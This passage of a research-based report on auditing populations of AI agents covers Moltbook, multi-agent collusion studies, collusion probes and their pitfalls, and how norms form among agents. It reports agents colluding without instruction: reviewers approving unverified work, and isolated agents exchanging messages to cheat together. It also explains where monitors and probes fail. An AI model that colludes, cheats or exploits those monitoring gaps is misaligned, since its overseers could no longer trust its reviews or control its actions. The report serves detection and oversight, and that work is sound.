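C and D would be worth investigating but not yet accusing, because 200 agents of this kind form 19,900 pairs, and about 100 of those pairs would look as coordinated by chance.

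Finding matched agents is difficult when the files are private. Roytburg and Ippolito's results suggest that an auditor could often infer the model from an agent's wording, although telling five known models apart in a simulation is easier than identifying an unknown one on Moltbook. The auditor could then run control agents with the likely model and the default files, show each one the same posts, and keep them from seeing each other's output. These agents can't coordinate, so any similarity between them must come from their shared model, files and posts.

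Tests for coordinated timing need their own comparison. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't communicate, but all received the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", so their guesses could still move together. One of Riedl's tests shifts the agents' records in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's pattern but breaks its alignment with the others.

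On Moltbook, an auditor could shift one agent's record by a whole number of timer periods, such as four, eight or twelve hours. If it still matches another agent's record just as well, their timers probably explain the match. If the match disappears, the agents were responding to something specific to that moment, which could be a shared plan or the news. To tell which, the auditor would have to look at other agents that had read the same news.

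A null model that matches real activity too closely can hide real coordination. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) applied four null models to 26 known influence operations, looking separately at seven kinds of action, such as reposts and hashtags. All four models keep what each account acted on but randomise the times. The loosest spreads the actions evenly over the whole period. The strictest draws each time from the moments when any account acted on the same item, so a rush to a viral post doesn't count as coordination.

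With the loosest model, the signal was strong enough for practical methods to detect in 84% of cases, but ordinary accounts also tended to look synchronised. With the strictest model, it was strong enough in 36% of cases, and half of all cases had no signal. Part of this drop occurred because the datasets included only a sample of ordinary accounts. This left many items with just two users, and the strictest model can't detect anything unusual if each of them acted once.

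Iannucci and colleagues also searched for groups of accounts that acted together unusually often. They found such groups in nearly every case, even when the groups had little to do with the operation. A tight cluster of agents on Moltbook is therefore not enough to show collusion.

The same trade-off applies to agents' instructions and to what they read. If ten colluding agents share a private file that tells them to promote a coin, comparing them only with one another would make their behaviour look normal. An auditor should match agents on files that anyone can get, such as OpenClaw's defaults, and treat a private file that only the suspects share as evidence of coordination. What agents read is harder, because a public post can itself contain the plan. If a post asks its readers to promote a coin and many do, each will look normal compared with the others. The auditor would have to compare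 them with similar agents that never saw the post.

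## How can an auditor tell collusion from ordinary cooperation?

Even if an auditor has good evidence that two agents planned something together, the plan may be harmless. Two coding agents are doing their job if they agree on who will fix which bug, but they are colluding if they agree to approve each other's fixes without reviewing them. In both cases the agents make a deal and keep to it, so a coordination detector should flag both.

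To tell collusion from ordinary cooperation, an auditor needs a standard for what the agents should have done. The auditor can then look for departures from that standard in the results of the agents' actions, in their messages or in the internals of their models. Without a standard, the auditor could repeat the mistake that made Wikipedia's routine reverts look like bot fights.

### Deciding what counts as collusion

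The standard can be a rule the agents are supposed to follow. *PROVE* (2026) describes an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents review each other's work. Each should accept only work it has verified, but a communication limit stops them from sending the log needed to verify it. Across ten models, agents started accepting work without the log in 93.6% of runs, although nobody had told them to collude. The work was correct in 87% of episodes, so an auditor checking only results would usually have missed that the reviews no longer checked anything.

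A rule can also forbid all contact. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated in July 2026 found a way to exchange messages. Some did so to help each other with their tasks, and many did so to cheat together. Every message broke the isolation rule, but sorting the messages by purpose was error-prone.

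*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion from the viewpoint of an outside party, such as a platform's operator. Agents collude if they have communicated, directly or through others, and then take actions which that party considers harmful. They don't have to gain anything, because it isn't clear that language models have consistent preferences. Ideally, the definition would also require the communication to have changed what the agents did. But testing this means rerunning events with a message removed, which an auditor usually can't do, so the definition requires only a correlation between the communication and the actions.

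### Comparing results with a shared goal

When a team's goal can be written as a score, an auditor can measure how far the agents fell short of it. In *COLOSSEUM*, first released in February 2026, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues used three such tasks, two of which they designed. In one, each agent represents a software engineer with private information about its skills and free time. The agents discuss a list of jobs, and then each picks one. The team gains points for every job done, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and when two agents pick the same job. The other two tasks are scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies through hospitals.

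A coalition is a group of agents within the team that may be pursuing a side goal, such as getting the best jobs for themselves. To see whether it succeeded, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is the reward it missed:

regret = best reward the agent could have had − reward it got.

The calculation of the best reward holds all the other agents' choices fixed. The coalition advantage is then

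mean regret of agents outside the coalition − mean regret of agents inside it.

Here is an invented example with four agents.

| Agent | In the coalition | Best available reward | Actual reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | No | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| D | No | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The coalition's mean regret is 0.5 and the others' is 3, so the coalition advantage is 2.5. A and B may have been lucky, so Nakamura and colleagues compare each result with a run in which the same two agents had no private channel. If A and B had an advantage of 2 in that run, the channel added only 0.5.

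Measuring an agent's regret with the other agents' choices held fixed can miss collusion. If A and B take the two rewarding jobs and leave two poor ones, C and D have no regret as long as they do the best they can with what is left. The team's overall regret, which compares its total score with the best possible total, shows the problem only if the team as a whole lost points. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually did better than the others, while overall regret stayed at its normal level.

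In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but did not tell them to collude. In a second version, they also told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. They tested 19 models and had another language model rate how collusive the messages were from 0 to 5.

| Change from runs without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
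| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The paper's abstract concludes that most models show a propensity to collude when they have a private channel. The 11 models that showed a rise are weak evidence for this, because any rise above zero counted. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average could easily be zero.

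Nakamura and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 randomly generated task set-ups instead of 10 and found a rise of 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). They call this result exploratory because they had picked the model for its high score in the first test. The original ten set-ups also seem to be among the 50, which would inflate the result. Smaller models tended to gain more advantage than larger ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low advantage in all three tasks.

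To use these measures, an auditor needs to know the team's goal, every agent's options and rewards, and which agents are in the suspected coalition. A company that runs its own team of agents may know the first two. If it doesn't know whom to suspect, it could calculate the advantage of every pair, but a team of six has 15 pairs, and the highest of 15 values will often look large by chance. The method can't be used on Moltbook, because thousands of operators with different aims never agreed on a goal.

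### Judging what agents say

The private channel had a clearer effect on what the agents said. It raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71) across the 19 models, even when the agents weren't told to collude.

The collusion without instruction that Nakamura and colleagues report may be little more than ordinary teamwork. On one of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In one of the messages they present as collusion, an agent says which task it is taking and suggests that its partner choose another to avoid duplicates, which is what the whole team should be doing. The same scale lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so the judge may also have given higher scores just because the channel was private. The channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge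 that they can't separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

Agents' messages were also a poor guide to their actions. Models whose messages became more collusive did not tend to gain more advantage. The correlation was −0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but don't act on the plan. For example, agents running on Kimi K2 had instructions to collude and apparently had better options available, but didn't take them.

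To check the judge, three people rated 36 of the transcripts. On whether collusion had occurred, the judge ranked the transcripts much as the people did (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order). The correlations were 0.37 and 0.42 for questions about attempts to influence or manipulate other agents. The people also agreed less with one another on those questions, so the lower correlations are partly due to the questions being hard to answer.

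An auditor might do better to ask a narrower question, whether two agents have made a deal. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which also studies agents that review each other's work, uses a test from Shi and colleagues for this. One agent must commit to accepting the other's work or propose a rule for both, and the other must agree in response. Two unrelated statements don't count, and the judge has to quote both sides. This distinguishes a deal from two agents that happen to do the same thing, and a person can check the quotations. An auditor could apply the test to public comments on Moltbook, but not to deals that agents make in private channels or never put into words.

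### How a collusion probe works

If the text doesn't settle the matter, an auditor with access to the models can use a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal numbers, called activations. In a study first released in April 2026, Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees of four agents that vote between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents had instructions to secretly steer the vote toward the worse option.

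1. Record each agent's activations and label them "colluding" or "honest".
2. Rescale the activations so that each has a mean of zero and the same spread, and fit a logistic regression, which gives every activation a weight.
3. Score a new agent by multiplying each of its activations *z*ₖ by the weight *w*ₖ and adding the results: *s* = Σ*w*ₖ*z*ₖ. A higher score means that the agent looks more like the colluders.
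4. Combine the scores for the group. One method takes the highest. Another subtracts the mean of the two lowest scores from the mean of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7.

Rose and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a colluding group scores higher than an honest one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For all four models they tested, the AUROC was 1.00 on committees that discussed unfamiliar subjects, and the best method for each model scored at least 0.99 on a card game that the probes had not been trained on.

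The probes did less well on six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and writing news. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups in tests on one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B. This figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs of these tasks, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8%.

### Three pitfalls in testing the probes

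In these experiments, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent did. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested for this and two related problems in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*

Their committees have three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B. The agents discuss a case in public for four rounds and then vote on two options, one of which the evidence supports. In 1,000 runs, a hidden subset of the agents receives a brief in one of the first three rounds, telling them to covertly push the other option (the target). Subsets of two or more also share a private channel. A monitor sees the public messages and the activations, but not the brief or the private channel. The 1,000 attempts include some by a single agent, which most definitions wouldn't count as collusion.

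Mohsin and Rahman also ran 1,900 honest committees, most of which resemble colluding ones in some way.

| Honest group | Runs | What the agents receive | Mistake the group exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary committee | 700 | Nothing extra | – |
| Honest coordinators | 600 | A brief with an honest motive and a private channel | Treating any private contact as collusion |
| Refusers | 300 | The collusion brief, and a note that they have decided to refuse | Treating the instruction as the act |
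| Open supporters | 150 | A preference for the target that they may disclose | Treating support for the target as collusion |
| Committees under cost pressure | 150 | A public notice that favours the target | The same |

One pitfall is scoring a run after the vote. Mohsin and Rahman call collusion successful if every colluder votes for the target, and honest agents rarely vote for it. A rule that flags any committee with a vote for the target has an AUROC of 0.990 without using any messages or activations, but it can't detect anything before the vote. When language models judged the transcripts, their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 if they had to decide before the vote. A real auditor may use the votes, but they are useful only if honest groups seldom reach the same result. In a second task, honest reviewers also approved some of the flawed code, and at a 1% false alarm rate the rule caught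 only 15% of collusion attempts.

The second pitfall is that a monitor may fail to distinguish colluders from agents that refuse to collude. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method did no better than chance at separating the two (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published monitor, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of the colluders, 85% of the refusers and 76% of the honest coordinators, but only 19% of agents in ordinary committees.

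They then trained a better probe, using the look-alike groups as examples of honest behaviour. It caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when they deleted the brief and the private messages and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In similar tests with two other models and with the code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may be because the probe was not trained on text with these parts missing. However, the probe also flagged 59% of the committees in which the instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, so it responds to more than what agents do.

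The third pitfall arises when comparing probes with text monitors. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option each public message supported and trained a classifier on the labels, but it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. The public messages contained little evidence of collusion, so the probe's large lead doesn't show that text monitors are poor at analysing text.

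Whether an auditor should worry about these silent attempts depends on the auditor's standard. They made up only 19% of the successful attempts, and roughly six in seven of them failed. An auditor concerned with harm could ignore most of them, but one enforcing a rule against secret deals could not.

Research on Twitter bots had the same problem when classifiers learned how researchers had collected and labelled the accounts. Hays and colleagues found that simple rules could even identify which dataset a bot of a given type came from. They recommend building simple models alongside complicated ones to expose such shortcuts. Mohsin and Rahman did this with a classifier that uses only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size. It separated colluders from members of ordinary committees with an AUROC of 0.88, but from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54. A high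 score is therefore much more informative when the honest agents in the test received the same instruction as the colluders.

### Can a probe detect the decision itself?

Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion brief and told them they could choose whether to follow it; 1,802 colluded and 560 refused. A probe trained on the clearest cases separated colluders from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. Since all the agents had the same prompt, the probe must have used something other than the instruction. It could still separate the two groups after the brief was gone, but with an AUROC of only 0.73.

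This decision probe is still a weak alarm. After further training on honest groups, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. If one group in a hundred were colluding, only about 31% of its flags would be right. Its worst false alarms were honest coordinators, so it still does not fully separate private agreement from collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe that had relied on the brief ranked these agents above honest ones 99.5% of the time. But the threshold that had given 1% false alarms now flagged 21% to 28% of the honest committees. The decision probe flagged none of the honest committees, but it caught only 14% of the colluding ones. The test covered just ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected traces of the training text instead of the goal.

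Detection is least reliable when nobody has told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues repeated the experiment in which agents review each other's work. Three of their five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. At least one agent accepted work improperly in 229 of 480 rounds, but the agents mentioned colluding in their written justifications and reflections in only two of those rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have just shown poor judgement. When Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on Shi and colleagues' original runs, it scored 0.50. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89, because those agents had made their deals openly in the channel. The two results differ partly because Rose and colleagues examined the agents' explanations, while Mohsin and Rahman examined the agents' messages to each other, so an auditor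 should read both before examining the models' internals.

Probes also require the activations of every agent, which outsiders can't get for commercial models. Detection is harder when the agents run on different models. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports that, in a simulated auction, a monitor of the agents' internals had an AUROC of 0.993 when they all ran on one model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones.

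A company that hosts a model can read its activations, but it can usually also search the prompts for an instruction to collude. A probe would help most when the goal came from training and appears in no prompt. The company would first have to reset the probe's alarm threshold using honest agents doing the same work, because even moving the stronger probe between the committee and code-review tasks raised its false alarm rate from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and to 4% in the other.

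## Can drift and harmful norms be seen in what agents post?

Colluding agents have an agreement that an auditor may be able to find, but norms and drift can both arise without one. An auditor looking for either has to compare behaviour over time and work out why it changed. Working out why is harder, because a population can change a great deal while every agent in it stays the same.

### The bot that signed other people's comments

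In one well-documented case, a bot changed a norm on Wikipedia. Stuart Geiger, who later co-wrote the large study of bots' reverts, describes it in a chapter of *Critical Point of View* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2011).

Wikipedia's discussion pages worked like its articles, so the software didn't automatically show who had written a comment or when. Under a guideline, editors were supposed to sign their comments by typing four tildes, which the software turned into a name and a time. Many didn't, and other editors sometimes added the missing details by hand, occasionally weeks later.

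An editor called Hagerman wrote a bot to do this immediately. Wikipedia's bot reviewers approved it in about a day, and no other editors joined the discussion. HagermanBot began running on 3 December 2006. It signed 790 comments on its first day and made about 5,000 edits over the next five days.

Some editors soon complained that the bot's label embarrassed them by making it look as if they had broken a rule. One editor, Sensemaker, always signed by typing the name by hand, without a timestamp. The bot didn't recognise this as a signature and added its label, which Sensemaker usually removed. This happened about a dozen times in a few days. When Sensemaker complained, Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to exempt Sensemaker's comments, but withdrew the exemption after another editor argued that discussions need timestamps.

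The bot's supporters said it was only applying the existing guideline, so anyone who disagreed should try to change the guideline. Its opponents replied that a person who occasionally corrects a comment is very different from a program that corrects everyone at once. Another editor, Rich Farmbrough, thought Hagerman was right about the guideline but should still let people opt out, because bots ought to be "better behaved than people". Hagerman agreed the next day.

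The compromise spread to other bots. Farmbrough created a marker that editors could put on their own pages to keep bots away. It only worked if a bot's programmer had written the bot to check for it. But the reviewers started asking for this check, and soon refused some bots that didn't offer a way to opt out.

The bot, which only looked for missing signatures, turned a weak norm that people should sign their comments into a strict one. Arguments about the bot also led to a new norm that bots should leave people alone if asked. Nobody had set out to create that norm.

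The case also shows that a simple count can mislead. The share of comments with a name and a time would have jumped on 3 December even if no commenter had changed their habits. The complaints, exemptions and refused applications are better evidence of a norm, because they show what people expected of each other and of bots.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Agents built on language models can develop a convention without any such argument. In an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 24 agents running on the same model played a simple naming game. Its steps were:

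1. The program picked two agents at random.
2. Each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
4. Each agent's next prompt listed its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points.

The prompt told agents to maximise their own points. It didn't mention that they were part of a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing. Even so, every population settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

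Some letters won more often than chance would predict. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third turn, they chose it 56% of the time.

The difference came from how agents responded to their history. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, next chose M 55% of the time. If the model had treated the letters alike, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would have chosen Q 55% of the time, but it did so only 15%. As more agents played M, others met it more often and switched to it too.

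A test of single agents with empty memories would have missed this bias. An auditor could find it by testing one agent with every possible memory, because two letters and five remembered meetings allow only 1,365 memories. An agent with months of free text in its notes has too many possible memories to test this way.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added agents that always played the other. With enough of these committed agents, all the others switched.

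The share of committed agents needed to replace the weaker convention varied widely between models. With Llama 3 70B, 2% was enough, which is one agent in a population of 48. With Llama 2 70B, it took up to 67%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. These results aren't quite comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings instead of five. Still, an auditor can't assume that the threshold of about 25% found in a similar experiment with people applies to agents.

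### Larger groups and different networks

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same game to study how group size affects the outcome. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then simulated populations by drawing from these probabilities, which takes far less computation than running a model for every move. They checked that the results closely matched those from real agents.

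The experiments used eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. In groups of 24 agents, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For the pair "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly identical preferences, but populations of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

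Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so the model's built-in tendencies determine the result every time.

Flint and colleagues describe this limit with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. Then

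d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, and the sum counts agents arriving in it. The equation is deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same result. The population size needed for this to hold depends on the model and the words. Two agents were enough for one pair of words, while another pair needed about 10,000. Large Llama populations sometimes failed to agree on two of the pairs.

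A small trial can therefore mispredict how a large deployment will behave. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups reversed this preference only when they had six or more members, so a test on pairs would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups. But each of these populations ran on a single model, and nobody knows whether populations that mix models become as predictable.

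Which agents meet also matters. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship stays the same ship after all its parts are replaced. Every agent started out either strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing. The researchers varied homophily, the tendency of agents to have ties with others who share their view, and ran each set-up ten times.

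When the two camps were equal in size and had many ties to each other, agents using a small Llama model soon moved toward agreement. When agents interacted only with their own side, their opinions changed more slowly and stayed divided. Agents using a small Gemma model hardly changed their opinions in any of the networks until the prompt also told them what their neighbours thought.

In one version, 10 of the 100 agents agreed at the start. When Llama agents knew their neighbours' opinions, agreement became the most common view in every network except the fully separated one. The minority may have persuaded the majority, but the result could also reflect language models' tendency to agree with what they are told, because the minority always held the positive view. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with a minority that disagreed. Cau and colleagues also studied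 opinions rather than norms, and agents can hold an opinion without expecting others to share it.

All of these experiments made agents respond to each other. The naming game rewarded them for matching, and the debates required them to react to an argument. The experiments show that agents can change one another under those conditions, but agents on a forum are free to ignore what they read.

### Did Moltbook's agents change one another?

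Much of what looked like shared culture on Moltbook was copying. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 active agents wrote about 129,000 posts and comments. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of these messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. One template, an advertisement for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, appeared 2,050 times. The messages that weren't duplicates had little wording in common, so agents were mostly repeating templates word for word rather than adapting them.

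The agents also had little conversation through which they could have influenced each other. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. When one agent replied to another, the other replied back at some point in only about 20% of cases. Over 40 days, *Form Without Function* found that the rate of replying back was 3.3% and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. But an agent can learn from a post without replying to it, so a lack of replies doesn't rule out influence.

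Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for influence more directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* by following the same agents over time. Their data run to 8 February 2026 and contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors. They converted the posts into embeddings and made three comparisons.

First, for every agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average of the earlier half of its posts with the average of the later half. Most agents changed only modestly, and in no common direction. They were as likely to move away from the forum's overall average as toward it.

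Second, they checked whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten, picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and measured whether the next ten posts were closer to the top three than to the bottom three. They then shuffled the scores and repeated the measurement. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, so agents showed no sign of repeating what had earned votes.

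Third, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If that post had influenced the agent, the later posts should have been more similar to it than the earlier ones were. But they moved no closer to it than to a random post from the same day.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents on Moltbook interact without influencing each other. These are well-designed comparisons, because they follow individual agents and include a null model. But they could have missed a good deal:

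- **Few votes:** So many posts get no upvotes that an agent's three "best" posts may have been no more popular than its three "worst".
- **Unusual agents:** The third comparison needs 40 posts from one agent in under two weeks. Agents that post this often may be the ones that pay least attention to others.
- **Topic instead of conduct:** An embedding mostly reflects what a post is about. If agents started naming their operators in posts about the same subjects as before, their embeddings might hardly change.
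- **Short period:** Twelve days may be too little time for drift to build up.

The data are therefore good evidence that Moltbook's busiest agents did not quickly converge on the same topics, but much weaker evidence that no norms were forming.

De Marzo and colleagues cover a much longer period, eight months, but they measure the whole forum rather than individual agents. Some patterns resemble those on human sites. A ten-hour-old post receives comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, and the tail of long-lasting discussions looked similar for posts from every month between February and August. Voting differs from that on Reddit, where a post with ten times as many comments typically has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has about six times as many (10^0.79 ≈ 6.2).

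They attribute such patterns to agents following majorities and favouring popular content, as agents do in some experiments. That is plausible, but a feed that shows everyone the same high-scoring posts could also concentrate attention without changing any agent. A stable pattern also doesn't show that the agents are stable, since discussions kept fading in much the same way even as most agents fell silent.

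### Did agents enforce any rules?

A norm should be visible in how agents treat those who break it. *Form Without Function* reports that Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 Moltbook posts for instructions that might lead other agents to do something risky. About 18% contained language that encouraged action, but toxic replies were rare. They saw this as a sign that agents regulate themselves.

Rare toxicity is weak evidence that agents enforce norms. Companies train language models to be polite, so agents might respond politely to everything. Better evidence would be that risky instructions attracted more objections than harmless ones and, ideally, that the agents who posted risky instructions then posted fewer of them.

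Agents on Moltbook rarely object to anything. *Form Without Function* used a classifier trained on human debates to label how comments related to the text they answered, and only 0.01% of comments counted as conflict. The classifier may miss mild disagreement, but downvotes were also rare. De Marzo and colleagues found that they made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes over eight months.

Harmful posts didn't generally attract more downvotes. *Form Without Function* identified the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments, who produced about a fifth of all such material. They received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, or 0.27 downvotes per 100 upvotes, which is about half the average for all authors in the data.

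However, 165 of those 218 downvotes went to one author, who received 2.8 downvotes per 100 upvotes, about five times the average. Software classed 99.1% of that author's output as harmful, but the labels are rough because it assigned them by comparing each text with a smaller set that people had checked. Agents may have been punishing that account, or a few hostile accounts may have cast most of the downvotes. Even so, the example shows that a total for ten authors can hide a possible case of enforcement.

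### When the share changes but no agent does

Suppose 20 of 100 agents follow a rule in March, and 40 of 100 follow it in June. The rule may be spreading from agent to agent, or the makeup of the population may have changed.

| Group | Followers in March | Followers in June |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agents that stay | 10 | 10 |
| 50 agents that leave | 10 | – |
| 50 agents that join | – | 30 |
| Whole population of 100 | 20 | 40 |

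The share has doubled, although no agent has changed its behaviour. When the population stays at *N* agents, an auditor can split the change into two parts:

change in share = (*S*₂ − *S*₁)/*N* + (*J* − *L*)/*N*.

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the numbers of followers, before and after, among the agents that stay. *J* is the number of followers among the agents that join, and *L* is the number among those that leave. Here the first part is (10 − 10)/100 = 0 and the second is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2, so the whole rise of 20 percentage points comes from turnover. If 15 of the agents that stayed and 25 of the newcomers had followed the rule in June, the total would still be 40, but 5 points of the rise would come from change within agents and 15 from turnover.

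Turnover on Moltbook is very high. *Form Without Function* found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent by the end of its 40-day study period. This figure somewhat overstates turnover, because it counts an agent as silent after only two days without activity. Even so, comparing the forum in February with the forum in June mostly means comparing different agents.

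An auditor can avoid this problem by following only agents that were active in both months, but those agents may not be typical. Their operators kept them running longer and may also have written their instructions more carefully.

Turnover can also help enforce a norm. Agents that break a rule might get no replies, and their operators might lose interest and switch them off. In the example, there is no sign of this, because 20% of the agents that left had followed the rule, the same share as among those that stayed. The rise came from newcomers, 60% of whom followed the rule.

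An auditor can next check when the newcomers started following the rule. If they followed it from their first post, they may have brought it with them or picked it up by reading the forum before posting. If they started only after several weeks, they may have learned it from other agents.

### Updates to models and instructions

Agents that stay can also change without influencing each other, because an operator can move an agent to a new model while keeping its name, notes and account. If 10 of the 50 agents that stayed started following the rule the day after such an update, the formula would count this as change within agents, even if none of them had influenced another.

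In the naming game, populations running on Qwen settled on "her" and those running on GPT-4o settled on "his", so changing the model might reverse a convention. The convention might also survive, since the new model would inherit memories full of the old word. Flint and colleagues didn't switch models partway through, so their results don't show which is more likely.

A developer with access to both models could separate the causes by running an agent four times, with each combination of old or new model and old or new notes. These are invented results for how often the agent follows the rule:

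| | Notes from March | Notes from June |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 22% |
| New model | 58% | 60% |

Changing the model makes a difference of 38 percentage points, compared with 2 for changing the notes, so the model update is the main cause. If the notes had made the larger difference, the developer would need to find out whether the new material came from other agents or from the operator.

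Shared instructions can cause sudden changes too. *Form Without Function* compared the Moltbook forum before and after six revisions to its instruction files, using archived copies. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist that agents follow on each visit, telling them not to post just because time had passed. Posts fell by 48%, from about 33,900 to 17,600 a day. The new checklist also told agents to upvote anything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. An auditor without the files could have mistaken the drop in posting for a new norm of posting less.

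Even in these comparisons, turnover among agents can look like the effect of an update. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average activity on an agent's first day fell from 33 actions to 4, and *Form Without Function* attributes the drop to the limit. But the number of new agents in the comparison rose from 24,478 to 68,629, so the later arrivals may have been a different kind of agent. They also averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, more than the limit allowed, so Moltbook can't have applied it consistently.

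### What would show that a norm exists

Repetition shows that many agents do the same thing, but that behavior is a norm only if they also expect it of each other. The phrase "my human" appeared in about 9% of messages in Holtz's data, but agents could have copied it from Moltbook's instructions without caring whether others used it.

In the earlier example of a norm of revealing operators' private affairs, an auditor could start by counting the posts that reveal them. The auditor could then check whether discreet agents became more open after reading such posts, compared with agents on the same model and instructions that hadn't read them. A difference would show that the posts influenced agents, but not that a norm had formed.

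To test whether agents expect each other to name their operators, researchers could publish pairs of posts that are identical except that one gives an invented operator's name and the other withholds it. They would assign the two versions at random to similar submolts and times. If agents regularly criticised or ignored the version that withheld the name, that would be direct evidence of a norm. The evidence would be stronger if agents that had received such criticism then became more open about their operators.

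Replies would be more useful than downvotes in this test. Moltbook has about one downvote for every 100 posts, according to figures from De Marzo and colleagues. With 100 posts of each version, the researchers would expect about one downvote per group, so even a threefold difference could easily be due to chance.

Another test is to remove the behaviour's source and see whether the behaviour continues. If Moltbook deleted "my human" from its files and agents that joined later still started saying it, they would probably have learned it from other agents. The equivalent in the naming game is that a strong convention continues when every agent remembers only meetings in which the convention held.

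Some harmful norms would leave little evidence in what agents post. If agents came to expect each other to keep quiet about mistakes, the forum would contain fewer reports of mistakes, but the same would happen if the agents had become more careful. To tell these apart, an auditor could plant a known error where several agents will find it and count how many report it.

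## What rules and records make a population of agents auditable?

Many of the checks in earlier sections need facts that outsiders can't see, such as who runs an agent, what it has read, or whether its operator asked for a post. A site can require operators to disclose some of these facts before anything goes wrong. English Wikipedia already required such disclosure from bot operators in 2006, so its experience suggests which records help and how much work they take.

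### How Wikipedia approves a bot

In Wikipedia's bot policy, one editor compares bot approval to a driving licence. People can get into trouble for driving without a licence even if they drive well, and having one doesn't entitle a driver to run anyone over. Each approval covers a defined task.

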